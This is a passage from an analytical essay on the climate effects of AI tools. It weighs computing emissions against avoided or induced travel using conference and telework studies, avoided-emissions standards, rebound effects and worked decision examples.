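Change in emissions = change in trip probability × trip emissions + rebound + substitute + tool

A negative result is a saving. Suppose that a company's engineers would fly to a supplier in 10% of disputes without a translator and in 7% with one. A return flight emits one tonne, each request to the translator uses 0.3 Wh, and the electricity has a carbon intensity of 400 grams per kWh. The average dispute then looks like this:

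| Item | Emissions |
|---|---|
| Flights: 3% × 1,000 kg | −30 kg |
| Rebound, assumed to be a quarter of the saving | +7.5 kg |
| Four-hour video call on two 30-watt laptops | +0.1 kg |
| 1,000 requests to the translator | +0.12 kg |
| Total | −22.3 kg |

The call and the translator hardly affect the result. It depends almost entirely on the three percentage points and the rebound, which are both guesses in this example.

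When someone chooses between two tools, the counterfactual for using one is using the other. If a search system built on embeddings and a chatbot would lead to the same trips, travel can be left out of the comparison.

### The break-even point

At 400 grams per kWh, an answer that uses 0.3 Wh emits 0.12 grams. Travalyst's *Aviation*, a page from a coalition of travel companies, gives 466 kg as the typical emissions of an economy passenger flying one way from London Gatwick to New York. The Business Travel Magazine still reported that figure in August 2026. A return trip therefore emits 932 kg, about as much as eight million answers.

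A user who asks for 1,000 answers causes 120 grams of emissions. The tool breaks even if it lowers the chance of that flight by

120 g / 1,000,000 g = 0.012 percentage points,

or about one in 8,300. Shorter trips need a bigger change:

| Trip | Emissions | Equivalent number of answers | Break-even change for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km by petrol car | 3.1 kg | 26,000 | 3.9 percentage points |
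| London to Dublin and back by air | 112 kg | 930,000 | 0.11 percentage points |
| London to New York and back by air | 1,000 kg | 8.3 million | 0.012 percentage points |

A tool that uses more energy has to prevent more travel to offset its emissions. Hausfather's programming agent used about 150 Wh per prompt, which produces 60 grams of emissions at the same carbon intensity. A thousand such prompts would have to lower the chance of the New York flight by 6 percentage points.

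The amount of extra travel that would cancel one tool's advantage over another depends on the difference in their energy use. If an embedding model uses 0.01 Wh for a task and a generator uses 0.3 Wh, the embedding model emits about 0.12 grams less CO2 per request. One extra transatlantic return flight for every 8.6 million requests would cancel that saving.

A flight's emissions are also uncertain. *How much CO2 does your flight emit* (2024), from the airlines' trade association IATA, compares several calculators on the London to New York route. Burning a kilogram of jet fuel releases 3.16 kg of carbon dioxide. Google Flights uses a factor of 3.84, which also covers producing the fuel, and the UK environment department uses 5.40. For the same amount of fuel, these factors give 0.77, 0.93 and 1.31 tonnes for the return trip.

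Some calculators add the warming from condensation trails and other effects of flying at altitude. IATA considers these methods scientifically immature, though airlines have an interest in a low figure. *Advanced flight emissions calculator built by Surrey* (Gould, 2025) reports that a flight's full footprint can be more than double the industry's estimates, especially in premium cabins. Doubling the emissions would halve the break-even to 0.006 percentage points. This change is small compared with the uncertainty about whether the person would have flown at all.

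Flights, like electricity, have different average and marginal emissions. Emissions per passenger are an average, but an airline doesn't cancel a flight because one seat is empty. In the short run, one person staying at home saves only the small amount of fuel needed to carry that person. If many people fly less for years, airlines schedule fewer flights, and the average becomes a better estimate of the emissions saved.

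### Tools that cause trips

A tool can increase emissions by introducing people who then travel to meet. Suppose a research network uses an embedding model to suggest collaborators to its 10,000 members. At 0.01 Wh per member, the embeddings use 100 Wh and cause 40 grams of emissions. If the suggestions lead to ten extra return flights of a tonne each and replace four others, the net increase is six tonnes, or 150,000 times the emissions from running the model.

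Tools that make trips easier to plan can have the same effect. If one in every thousand users of a travel assistant takes an extra flight because planning it was easy, that adds an average of 1 kg of emissions per user, equal to the emissions from 8,300 answers. The assistant may also suggest a train to someone who would otherwise have flown, so it isn't obvious in advance whether it raises or lowers total emissions.

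Matching tools can also change the length of trips. A job site that ranks vacancies by how well they suit the applicant may find someone a better job further from home. Adding distance to the ranking would use almost no extra energy and could reduce emissions far more than switching to a more efficient model.

### What conference studies measured

Researchers have estimated the emissions from conference travel that remote attendance could replace. In *An analysis of ways to decarbonize conference travel after COVID-19*, Klöwer, Hopkins and colleagues (2020) studied the 2019 Fall Meeting of the American Geophysical Union in San Francisco. They located the home institutions of 24,008 presenters, assumed everyone who came from more than 400 km away had flown, and scaled the result up to all 28,000 attendees. The estimated travel emissions were about 80,000 tonnes, or nearly 3 tonnes per person.

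Emissions per delegate varied widely around that average. The 22% of delegates who took flights of under 1,500 km caused only 2% of the emissions, or about 0.26 tonnes each. The 36% who came from outside North America caused 75%, or about 6 tonnes each. A tool that replaces only the trips of nearby delegates would therefore save less than a tenth of the emissions estimated from the average. The third step of the calculation needs the emissions of the trips that the tool actually replaces.

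Tao, Steckel and colleagues (2021), in *Trend towards virtual and hybrid conferences*, compared the online 2020 meeting of the American Center for Life Cycle Assessment with a hypothetical in-person version. The meeting had 536 participants, and the analysis used the 383 whose locations were known. It covered food, accommodation, preparation and computing as well as travel. They estimated 840 kg per participant in person and 46 kg online, a cut of 94%.

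The calculation assumes that everyone who logged on would otherwise have made the trip, so it can overstate the saving. Klöwer and colleagues report that the European Geosciences Union typically has 16,000 people at its annual meeting in Vienna, but 26,000 attended when it went online in May 2020, free of charge. Counting 26,000 avoided trips instead of 16,000 would overstate the saving by more than 60%. Even 16,000 may be too many for that year, because the pandemic had closed or cancelled many conferences, and without the online meeting there might have been no meeting.

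If only half of the online participants would have travelled, the saving in the example of Tao and colleagues is still about 374 kg per participant, down from 794 kg. It disappears only if fewer than about one in 18 would have travelled. The actual threshold is even lower, because the 46 kg counted for each online participant includes food and household electricity that people would have used anyway.

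Hybrid conferences give more mixed results. With half of the participants online, emissions were about two thirds lower than for a fully in-person conference with the same number of venues. But in these scenarios, venues and online participants were chosen to minimise travel, and an online option saves little if the people who live furthest away still attend in person. When in-person attendance was given priority instead and very long trips were allowed, modelled emissions rose to as much as 1,799 kg per participant, about twice the figure for an ordinary conference at one venue.

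Both conference studies model what could happen. They contain good data on where people live, but no observations of people choosing between travelling and staying at home.

### Telework and its rebounds

Researchers have studied telework for much longer and have had time to observe what people do when they no longer commute. *A systematic review of the energy and climate impacts of teleworking* (Hook, Court and colleagues, 2020) searched more than 9,000 articles and found 39 with relevant estimates. Of these, 26 found that telework reduced energy use or travel, five found an increase, three found no effect, and five were unclear.

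The results depend on how much each study counted and how well its researchers carried it out:

| Type of study | Studies that found a saving |
|---|---|
| Commuting only | 15 of 19 |
| Wider scope | 11 of 20 |
| Rated poor | 11 of 14 |
| Rated average | 8 of 11 |
| Rated good | 7 of 14 |

A study that counts only commuting is almost certain to find a saving, because it leaves out most of what people do with the time they gain. None of the 39 studies covered all four of commuting, other travel, home energy and office energy.

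One American study in the review, by Henderson and colleagues (1996), found that people who worked from home travelled 67% less than ordinary commuters on days at home but 54% more on other days. If a commuter's daily distance is 1, someone who works at home for *d* days out of five travels

0.33 × d + 1.54 × (5 − d)

in a week. This equals the commuter's total of 5 at about 2.2 days. By these figures, someone who works from home on one or two days a week travels more than someone who never does.

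But the 54% is not necessarily an effect of telework, because people with long commutes have the most reason to work from home. *What might working from home mean for the geography of work* (2023) describes a small Californian study that found more evidence for this explanation than for telework causing people to move further out. Researchers can partly separate the two by following the same people over time. Two Dutch studies by de Vos and colleagues did this and found that telework lengthened commuting times by 5% and 12%. If distances grew by 12%, working from home one day a week would still cut weekly commuting by about 10%.

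Other trips can use up some of that saving. In an American survey from 2009, teleworkers made 4.18 non-work trips a day, compared with 3.77 for other workers. Someone who no longer passes the shops on the way home may need to make a separate trip to them. In Seoul, family members used the car more when the head of the household left it at home, though only in households with fewer cars than workers. *Changes and their effects on working and daily life time use allocation* (2025) cites a nationwide Japanese survey in which teleworkers went on more outings than other workers, especially for leisure.

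Tao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Climate mitigation potentials of teleworking*, included more of these effects than most earlier studies. They combined data on Microsoft employees with national surveys of how Americans travel, spend their time and use energy at home. Compared with working entirely on site, the estimated cut in emissions was:

| Days a week at home | Reduction |
|---|---|
| One | 2% |
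| Two to four | 11 to 29% |
| Five | 54% |

Working from home one day a week saved almost nothing because of longer commutes, extra trips and home energy use. The much larger saving at five days a week is probably due in large part to the office, since much of a building's energy use doesn't depend on how many people are in it. When attendance fell from 50% to 10%, emissions per on-site worker doubled. An employer saves most of the office energy only by giving up space, which is easier if people never come in.

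Travel other than commuting accounted for 79% of a fully remote worker's emissions, while computers and networks had a negligible effect. Even much more efficient software would therefore have changed the result very little. Five of the seven researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells software for remote work, and the paper discloses that they owned shares in the company. But the finding that occasional telework barely reduces emissions does little to promote that software.

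### From video calls to AI

None of these conference and telework studies tested an AI tool. They compare people who meet or work remotely with people who travel, and most of the technology they cover existed long before chatbots. The relevant comparison for a live translator is between video calls with and without translation. If the participants would have called each other anyway, the translator replaces no trip, even if it improves the conversation.

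Rottenberg and colleagues describe how some in the technology industry defend rising emissions from digital infrastructure by citing video meetings that replace flights. This is a sound argument for video meetings, but applying it to AI also requires showing that people travel less with the AI tool than with an ordinary video call.

The size of that step varies with the product. Translation can affect travel only where language was the obstacle. An AI assistant that diagnoses a broken machine from a photograph might save a technician's visit, but a wrong diagnosis could add a second one. For a matching tool, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The percentages from the telework results do not apply to these products, but the results are still useful as a list of rebounds to look for, such as longer journeys and extra leisure trips.

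### What the standards require

Companies call the emissions that a product saves elsewhere "avoided emissions". Two documents set out how to estimate them. One is Recommendation L.1480, written specifically for digital products by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The current version, ITU's *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (2025), replaced one from 2022. Its supporters include the telecoms companies Orange, Ericsson and Nokia, which have an interest in showing that digital products save emissions.

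The 2022 version divides effects into three orders, as Bergmark (2023), in *An introduction to Recommendation ITU-T L.1480*, explains:

- First-order effects come from making, running and disposing of the technology.
- Second-order effects come from using it, such as less commuting.
- Higher-order effects are wider changes in consumption and lifestyle, including rebounds.

Orange's *Recommendation L.1480 quantifies all usage-related CO2 impacts* gives the example of an employee who starts working from a second home. The avoided commute is a second-order effect, and the move to the second home is a higher-order one. Analysts draw all the effects in a "consequence tree" and add them up, counting both increases and reductions.

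The 2022 version of L.1480 allows three levels of assessment. The most thorough requires an estimate of higher-order effects, the middle level only requires identifying them, and the simplest can use rough screening data. Two studies can therefore both follow the recommendation even if one subtracts the rebound and the other only mentions it. Readers of a study "assessed under L.1480" should check which level it used and whether the assessment came before or after people used the product.

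The other document is *Guidance on Avoided Emissions* (2025), from the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of large companies. It sets three conditions, or "gates", that a company must meet before it claims avoided emissions. The company must have a climate strategy with targets in line with climate science, or be working towards such targets. The product must have recognised potential to cut emissions and must not serve the extraction or sale of fossil fuels. The saving must be measurable and significant compared with a reference scenario, the guidance's term for the counterfactual.

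A general chatbot would have difficulty passing the third gate. A translator sold for technical support has a fairly clear reference scenario, but people use a chatbot for thousands of purposes, most of which have nothing to do with travel.

Companies should also not subtract avoided emissions from their reported emissions or use them in net-zero claims, according to Global ELR's *wbscd publishes new guidance on avoided emissions* (2023), a law firm's summary of the first edition of the guidance. A company's footprint measures what it emitted, while avoided emissions depend on a hypothetical baseline (WBCSD, 2024). If an AI company emits a million tonnes and its customers avoid two million, its footprint is still a million tonnes.

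### How companies overstate savings

A fair baseline for estimating avoided travel includes the alternatives that people had at the time, and it changes as those alternatives improve. Choosing a more convenient baseline can easily exaggerate the saving. For example, a company might assume that every online participant would have flown, or compare a new translator with a world without video calls. It might also use 2019 as its baseline and credit its product with a fall in business travel that began with the pandemic.

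Several firms can also claim the same saving. Suppose a translated video call replaces a flight that would have emitted a tonne of greenhouse gases. The maker of the translator, the video platform, the laptop manufacturer and the network operator might each report a saving of one tonne, for a total of four. Each claim seems reasonable on its own, because the call might well have failed without any one of them. The firms could divide the tonne between them, but no division is obviously right, and WBCSD's *Guidance on Avoided Emissions v2.0* lists allocation as an optional step. A researcher who wants the total effect should count the trip once, without dividing the credit.

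The most common problem may be that companies and researchers report potential savings as if people had already achieved them. Of the 39 telework studies, 14 modelled future scenarios, and Hook and colleagues rated only two of those as good. The largest estimate in the review, an 80% cut in carbon emissions, assumes that everyone works from home five days a week. More realistic scenarios give much smaller savings. In one, all "information workers" in the US work from home four days a week, which cuts the country's energy use by about 2%. Making cars 20% more efficient would cut it by about 5.4%.

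Researchers who reuse such figures can drop their qualifications. *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (2025), which prepares data for long-term climate scenarios, cites Hook and colleagues for a net reduction in energy use of between 0.01% and 15%. That range comes from only the seven studies, out of 39, that estimated energy use directly. It leaves out the studies in which telework increased travel, so a scenario built on it could never show telework increasing energy use.

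Claims about the whole digital sector have a similar weakness. Rottenberg and colleagues discuss two widely cited reports in which the industry groups GSMA and GeSI claim that digital technology can save up to ten times as much carbon as it emits. Critics object that the reports extrapolate from small studies to the whole world with little evidence to justify it. Small studies usually cover applications chosen because they looked promising, and the average application is unlikely to do as well.

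### A trial that would measure the effect

A company with many foreign partners could test how a live translator affects travel by adding it to the video calls of some teams, chosen at random, and giving it to the rest a year later. All teams would use the same video software, so any difference in travel between the two groups would come from the translator. Randomising whole teams works better than randomising individuals, because one trip often serves several colleagues and teammates would share the tool.

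The company already has most of the data it needs:

- Travel bookings and expense claims show each trip's distance, means of transport and cabin class.
- Visitor records show whether partners travel to the company instead.
- The translator's logs show how many requests and tokens each team used.
- A short monthly survey can cover private travel and commuting.

Travel budgets should stay the same for both groups so that the trial records any rebound if teams use the money they save to take other trips. The trial should last at least a year, since a call may only postpone a visit. Rebounds that take longer to appear, such as moving house, would need a longer follow-up.

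The analysis should compare everyone who was offered the translator with everyone who wasn't, even if some teams never used it. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because the teams that use the translator most probably have the most foreign contacts and may travel more for that reason. Asking people which trips they avoided is cheaper but gives much weaker evidence. Few people can reliably say what they would have done without the translator, and they can't foresee the trips that a new contact will cause next year.

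The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

15.7 × variance / difference²

people. Suppose that employees take an average of one long-haul return flight a year, with a variance of 1. To detect a 10% reduction, each group needs 15.7 × 1 / 0.1² ≈ 1,600 people. A real trial would need more, because some people fly far more than others and members of a team tend to travel together.

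Even if the study found no difference, the effect on travel could still be larger than the translator's own emissions. With 1,600 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.07 flights per person per year. At a tonne of emissions per flight, that is 70 kg, equal to the emissions from 580,000 answers. The break-even change for 1,000 answers a year is 0.012 percentage points, and detecting it would take more than a billion people in each group.

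## Deciding whether energy per task or system-level effects should govern

People who disagree about the environmental effects of AI often accept similar figures for the energy of a single prompt, but differ on what those figures should be used to decide. Some want buyers to choose tools by energy per task. Others care more about how a tool changes behaviour, or about the total electricity data centres use. Still others think personal use of a chatbot is too small to worry about.

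### The case for energy per task

A standard test such as Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score* lets buyers compare models, because everyone measures the same thing. Hugging Face suggests that companies ask for scores in calls for tender and write penalties for missing energy data into contracts. Governments could also require a minimum efficiency for models that have many users or run continuously.

Developers can also lower energy per task, for example by using a smaller model, and these savings are hard to exaggerate because anyone with an H100 can rerun the test on an open model. There is no similar way to check how many flights a tool prevented, because nobody can observe how many people would have taken without it. The energy test is a weaker check for closed models, because their developers run it themselves and sign a statement that the results are accurate.

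A contract should require energy figures in watt-hours rather than star ratings, though. The scheme rates text generators within three classes, based on the hardware they need: up to 20 billion parameters, up to 66 billion, and larger. A five-star model in the largest class may therefore use far more energy than a one-star model in the smallest.

The score doesn't measure what people do with a model. If a company uses the same model to find oil and to forecast wind power, the score is the same for both.

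### The case for system-level effects

Rottenberg and colleagues use a framework by Hilty and Aebischer that divides the effects of digital technology into direct, enabling and systemic ones, much like the three orders in Recommendation L.1480. Direct effects are always bad for the environment. Enabling effects can save resources, as when software optimises a heating system, or increase their use, as when an update makes an old phone useless. Direct effects are the easiest to measure but not necessarily the largest.

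The estimated savings from AI are large. According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, wider adoption of existing AI applications in areas such as industry, transport and buildings could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. Better control of heating and air conditioning, for instance, can save around 10% of a building's energy. LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* puts the potential savings in power, transport and food at 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes a year by 2035. Rottenberg and colleagues report that the IEA expects all data centres to emit about 320 million tonnes in 2030, so the potential savings are 4 to 17 times as large.

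Both estimates describe what could happen if people adopt AI widely and use it well. They don't support every use of AI. A heating controller doesn't need a chatbot, so its savings don't justify running one. Rottenberg and colleagues point out that much AI use, such as making videos for entertainment or marketing, has no environmental purpose.

System-level effects can also be harmful. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, describe a deal in which Microsoft's AI was to help ExxonMobil produce an extra 50,000 barrels of oil a day. A group of Microsoft employees estimated that the added emissions could be several times what Microsoft planned to remove from the air that year, but the company left them out of its carbon accounts.

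Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the extra oil would emit about 7.8 million tonnes a year. That equals the emissions from 28 trillion chatbot prompts, at an estimated 0.28 grams per prompt including training and hardware. ChatGPT users would take 30 years to send that many at their July 2025 rate of about 2.5 billion prompts a day.

But the true effect of the deal is smaller than 7.8 million tonnes, because some of the oil would replace oil from elsewhere. The amount replaced depends on the market. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) argues that AI can increase demand for oil and gas by making them cheaper to extract, which would slow the move away from fossil fuels.

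### Total demand and the rebound effect

Luccioni leads AI Energy Score but doesn't think efficient models are enough. Luccioni and colleagues argue that efficiency can increase total consumption, as the economist William Stanley Jevons observed for coal in the 19th century. They think asking whether AI is "net positive or net negative for the climate" is too simple, because the answer also depends on business incentives, policy and social habits.

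*Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, distinguishes two kinds of rebound. A direct rebound occurs when people use an AI system more because it has become more efficient. An indirect rebound occurs when AI saves them time or money and they spend it on other things that use resources.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) names two conditions for a direct rebound: an improvement in efficiency, and demand that responds to it. How demand responds determines whether total energy use rises or falls. Economists measure this response as elasticity. If the price falls by some factor, the number of prompts grows by that factor raised to the power of the elasticity.

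Google's energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Suppose that the price of a prompt had fallen by the same factor:

| Elasticity | Number of prompts | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 times as many | 83% less |
| 1 | 33 times as many | No change |
| 1.5 | 190 times as many | 5.7 times as much |

Nobody has a good estimate of how much demand for AI changes with cost. Many people use chatbots for free, so a lower cost affects them only if it changes what companies offer.

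The size of the rebound also depends on what kind of efficiency improves. In Wickham's example, electricity was only about 4% of the price of AI. Halving only the electricity used per request would lower the price by 2%. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, people would use only 3% more AI, so total energy would still fall by over 48%. But software that lets each processor handle twice as many requests also reduces the hardware needed, which can lower the price much more and cause a much larger rebound.

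Past growth doesn't settle whether energy per task or system-level effects should govern. Between 2015 and 2022, data centres' workload grew by 340% and their energy use, excluding cryptocurrency, by 20 to 70%, according to figures that Rottenberg and colleagues cite. So the energy needed for the same work fell by roughly 60 to 70%. At 2015 efficiency, the work done in 2022 would have used almost 900 terawatt-hours instead of 240 to 340. But companies would not have done all that work if computing had stayed so expensive. Some of the growth was a rebound from greater efficiency, and some would have happened anyway as more people came online.

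Luccioni and colleagues also acknowledge a reason to distrust forecasts. Koomey and Masanet argue that the runaway energy use predicted during the dot-com boom never happened. Much of the error came from poor data and from efficiency improving faster than expected. AI may not follow the same path, though, and total demand is already growing quickly. Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA's main projection, as cited by Rottenberg and colleagues, is about 1,000 TWh in 2030, or 3%. AI's share of this electricity is uncertain because data centres do much other work and researchers define AI differently.

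Economic growth from AI could cause more warming than the data centres themselves. Based on the En-ROADS climate simulation model, MIT Sloan (2026) expects direct emissions from AI and data centres to add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100. If AI also raised the world's economic output by 25%, MIT Sloan estimates that expected warming in 2100 would rise from 3.3°C to 3.6°C.

Someone choosing office software can do little about system-level effects, but governments can do much more. MIT Sloan argues that a strong carbon price and other policies could keep warming below 2°C even as AI transforms the economy. Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* concludes that voluntary commitments by AI companies probably won't be enough. Total demand is the right measure for government policy and for planning power grids. It is less useful for choosing between two tools,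 although people may use the more efficient one more often.

### Whether personal use is too small to matter

The writer Andy Masley thinks nobody should limit their use of chatbots for the sake of the climate. In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, he estimates that a prompt causes 0.28 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, including training, hardware and idle processors, or about 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions. He compares avoiding chatbots to saving money by buying one fewer gumball a month.

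By that figure, 1,500 prompts add 1% to a day's emissions, which Masley rounds to about 1,000 prompts. In a July 2026 interview, *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), he gave a range of 200 to 1,000. The low end implies about 2 grams per prompt, but few people send even 200 prompts a day.

The estimate of 0.28 grams may be slightly too high, since it assumes that data centres use electricity 48% more carbon-intensive than average, the doubtful figure from Guidi and colleagues.

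In *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, Innes (2026) accepts that one text prompt causes only a fraction of a gram of emissions but objects to calling the total negligible. If each of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts used 0.24 Wh, Google's figure, they would use about 600 megawatt-hours a day. Innes writes that the yearly total is roughly the household electricity use of a small city.

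Measured against all data centres, it is still very little:

| Assumption | Electricity per year | Share of data centre use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh | 0.22 TWh | 0.05% |
| The same prompts at 0.73 Wh, the mean from Oviedo and colleagues | 0.67 TWh | 0.16% |
| Two billion people, 100 prompts a day each, at 0.24 Wh | 17.5 TWh | 4% |

The last row shows the future that Innes warns about, in which a couple of billion people each send about a hundred prompts a day. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users, who averaged fewer than three prompts a day. Innes is right that small amounts of energy can add up, but ordinary text chats explain little of the growth in data centres. Masley also points out that personal chatbot use is a tiny part of AI's energy use.

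Innes has a better objection, that an "average prompt" hides too much variation in energy use. Energy use depends on whether someone asks for text or video, whether the model reasons first, and whether an agent then makes many more calls. Rottenberg and colleagues report an IEA estimate that generating a six-second video takes about 115 Wh, which is the same as 380 text answers.

Wickham's heavy use of programming agents is a good test of Masley's argument. Wickham estimates that it emits about 780 kg of carbon dioxide a year, not counting training or hardware. The lower energy figures calculated earlier from the same token counts would reduce this to as little as 200 kg. By Masley's figures, the average American emits about 15 tonnes a year, so Wickham's agents would add 1 to 5% to that, or 4 to 17% to the global average footprint of 4.7 tonnes.

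That is less than the estimated 25,400 kg from Wickham's 45 flights in a year, but it is still too much to dismiss. "Too small to matter" therefore fairly describes ordinary chatting but not heavy agent use.

Masley and Innes disagree more about the word "negligible" than about what to do. Masley prefers systematic change to changes in personal habits. In an earlier Times Higher Education article, *Academics should not feel guilty about AI use’s environmental impact*, Innes called for holding developers accountable. Masley also agrees with the case for system-level effects, arguing that most of AI's environmental impact will come from how people use it. One of Masley's examples is Google Maps, which shortens many car trips but may also encourage people to drive more.

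### Does AI emit less than a human writer?

In their 2024 article *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues found that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon per page of text than a human writer, and 310 to 2,900 times less per image than a human illustrator.

The writer's figure is based on a person's total footprint. Someone in the US emits about 15 tonnes a year, or 1.7 kg an hour. At 300 words an hour, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes, so the writer emits 1.4 kg in that time. A ChatGPT query emits 2.2 grams, including a share of the emissions from training.

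The 1.4 kg attributed to the writer covers food, heating, driving and everything else in that person's life, and most of those emissions continue when AI writes the page. The same method would also attribute 1.4 kg to 50 minutes of sleep. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin) makes the general point that a chatbot's effect depends on what would have happened without it.

What matters here is how the writer spends the 50 minutes that AI saves. Tomlinson and colleagues give about 27 grams for running a laptop while writing the page. Using that figure and the earlier one for a petrol car, the change in emissions per page is:

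| What the writer does instead | Change in emissions |
|---|---|
| Stops existing for 50 minutes, as the comparison implies | −1,400 g |
| Switches off the laptop and goes for a walk | −25 g |
| Does other work on the same laptop | +2 g |
| Drives 10 km | About +3,100 g |

The comparison also counts the human writer's whole footprint but omits that of the person who has to prompt the AI and check its page. If this takes ten minutes and that person's whole footprint is included, the AI page causes about 290 grams of emissions. Writing the page without AI then causes only five times as much, rather than hundreds of times.

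Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out rebound effects and job losses, and that AI can't replace people in every task. Their figures, 2 grams for a query and 27 grams for the laptop, are still useful for comparing the equipment, but they don't show that replacing writers with AI cuts emissions. An employer might save some energy by closing an office, but that saving would need its own estimate.

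Some of Masley's arguments have the same weakness. Masley writes that a prompt saves energy if it shortens a computer task by a minute, but this is true only if the user then switches the computer off. Masley also argues that people who spend hours with a chatbot probably use less energy than they otherwise would, but that depends on what they would have been doing instead, which could be driving or sleeping.

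### A decision procedure

These positions fit together better than the debate suggests, because the right measure depends on the decision. For a choice between two tools, A and B, the difference in emissions is

(computing A − computing B) + (wider effects A − wider effects B).

Either tool can be "no AI" or whatever people use now. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Define the job, the minimum quality, and what people would do without the new tool.
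2. Estimate computing emissions for a year of expected use as well as for one task, since people may use a cheaper or faster tool more often.
3. If both tools change behaviour equally, the second bracket is zero. Energy per task then decides, adjusted for any difference in carbon intensity or in how often people use each tool.
4. If they change behaviour differently, estimate a range for the difference and compare it with the break-even value, at which the two brackets cancel. If the whole range is on one side of that value, the answer is clear.
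5. If nobody has measured the wider effects, or the range includes the break-even value, report the two brackets separately. Do not subtract one from the other.

Step 3 is easy to abuse because a seller can just declare that two tools have the same effects. That claim should be supported, for example by evidence that the same people use both tools for the same task with similar results. If the effects differ, even a very efficient tool can lose its advantage. A tool that uses a twenty-fourth of the energy per task uses more energy in total if people use it more than 24 times as often.

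The fifth step has a different weakness, which is that people tend to decide by the precise number when the other line of the report says "unknown". Printing the break-even value next to the unknown makes this less likely, because readers can see when a very small change in behaviour would reverse the result. If a company has to choose before it has better evidence, it can use the tool with lower computing emissions for now and run a trial, as long as switching later is easy.

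### Searching the same documents

Suppose 200 employees each look up 20 things a day in the company's documents, 220 days a year, for a total of 880,000 lookups a year. They could use embedding search, which returns a list of passages, or a chatbot that finds passages and writes an answer. Both need an index of embeddings, so the index doesn't affect the difference in energy use between them.

Embedding a short query with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 3 joules, or 0.002 Wh with the higher of the data centre factors used earlier. A chatbot answer takes about 0.3 Wh. At 400 grams per kWh, a year of use looks like this:

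| Tool | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search, shared service | 2 kWh | 0.8 kg |
| Chatbot, one answer per question | 264 kWh | 106 kg |
| Agent, 50 Wh per question | 44,000 kWh | 17,600 kg |

The agent's figure is the low end of Watershed's estimate for an agent's task, which is itself uncertain.

The chatbot may save reading time, but this probably won't save energy, because employees will keep using their laptops until the end of the day. If they turned their laptops off a minute earlier instead, that would make up for the 0.3 Wh used by the answer, which would run a 30-watt laptop for 36 seconds. If both tools lead people to the right document equally often, there is no other obvious difference in behaviour, and the choice should be based on energy per task, which is lower for embedding search.

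The one exception is when the company reserves an H100 for the search tool. The idle processor alone then uses about 600 kWh a year, more than twice as much as the hosted chatbot.

Choosing between search and a simple chatbot changes the company's emissions by about 105 kg a year, or half a kilogram per employee. A somewhat better answer rate could easily matter more to the company than that difference. Choosing between a simple chatbot and an agent affects emissions far more.

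### A tool meant to replace meetings

An AI tool that collects updates and writes a summary might make a weekly meeting unnecessary. If a team of eight meets online, cancelling a one-hour meeting saves at most 240 Wh of laptop energy, and probably nothing, since they will keep working. The tool also uses little energy, since 20 requests per meeting at 0.3 Wh each total 6 Wh and cause 2.4 grams of emissions.

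If two of the eight drive 10 km each way to attend, their trips emit 12.4 kg. The tool offsets its own emissions if it prevents one such meeting in about 5,000. Energy per task is therefore almost irrelevant, and the choice should depend on whether the tool reduces the team's travel.

The company can't assume that the tool will prevent the trips. The summaries may reveal disagreements that lead to extra meetings, or the two people may drive to the office for another reason. A shared document might also have replaced the meeting without any AI, in which case the avoided trips shouldn't be attributed to the tool.

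Suppose a pilot finds that the tool's effect on the number of in-person meetings is somewhere between a 10% fall and a 4% rise. Travel emissions per scheduled meeting then change by between −1,240 and +500 grams. The break-even value lies within that range, so the company should report 2.4 grams for computing and an unclear effect on travel. Reporting the midpoint, a saving of 370 grams, would hide the possibility that emissions rose.

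If a larger trial narrowed the range to between 3% and 10% fewer meetings, the whole range would be well beyond break-even. The company could then reasonably say that the tool reduces emissions, and whether the tool itself emits 2 grams or 10 would hardly affect that conclusion.

### A company-wide rollout

In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, Masley describes people who wanted to buy chatbot access for large organisations but were refused because of worries about the environmental effects of individual prompts. The procedure shows when such a refusal makes sense.

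Consider a company with 10,000 employees. Most would send 20 chatbot prompts a day, but 500 programmers would use agents as heavily as Wickham does. With Masley's figure per prompt and 220 working days, the yearly emissions are:

| Use | Employees | Per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 9,500 | 1.2 kg | 12 tonnes |
| Programming agents | 500 | 200 to 780 kg | 100 to 390 tonnes |

The chatbot's emissions per person equal those from driving a petrol car about 4 km, so they are a poor reason to refuse it. The agents cause at least 90% of the total emissions, although only 5% of employees use them. A rule about careful prompting would affect almost none of the emissions. The company would reduce emissions more by giving programmers a lower-energy model for routine work, or by setting a yearly limit on agent use.

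These figures describe new use. If many employees already use a chatbot privately, an official one partly replaces that, and the increase is smaller.

The wider effects don't cancel here, because the alternative is to have no tool or keep the present ones. Staff may travel less because they can solve problems remotely, or more because the company wins more foreign customers. Computing emits 11 to 40 kg per employee per year. If a return flight emits one tonne, a change of 0.01 to 0.04 flights per employee per year would equal the computing emissions.

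Even a trial with all 10,000 employees, half with the tools and half without, could reliably detect only a change of about 0.06 flights or more, using the variance assumed in the earlier trial. If the trial detects an effect, the company should include it. Otherwise, it should report the computing emissions, the measured change in travel with its margin of error, and the break-even value.

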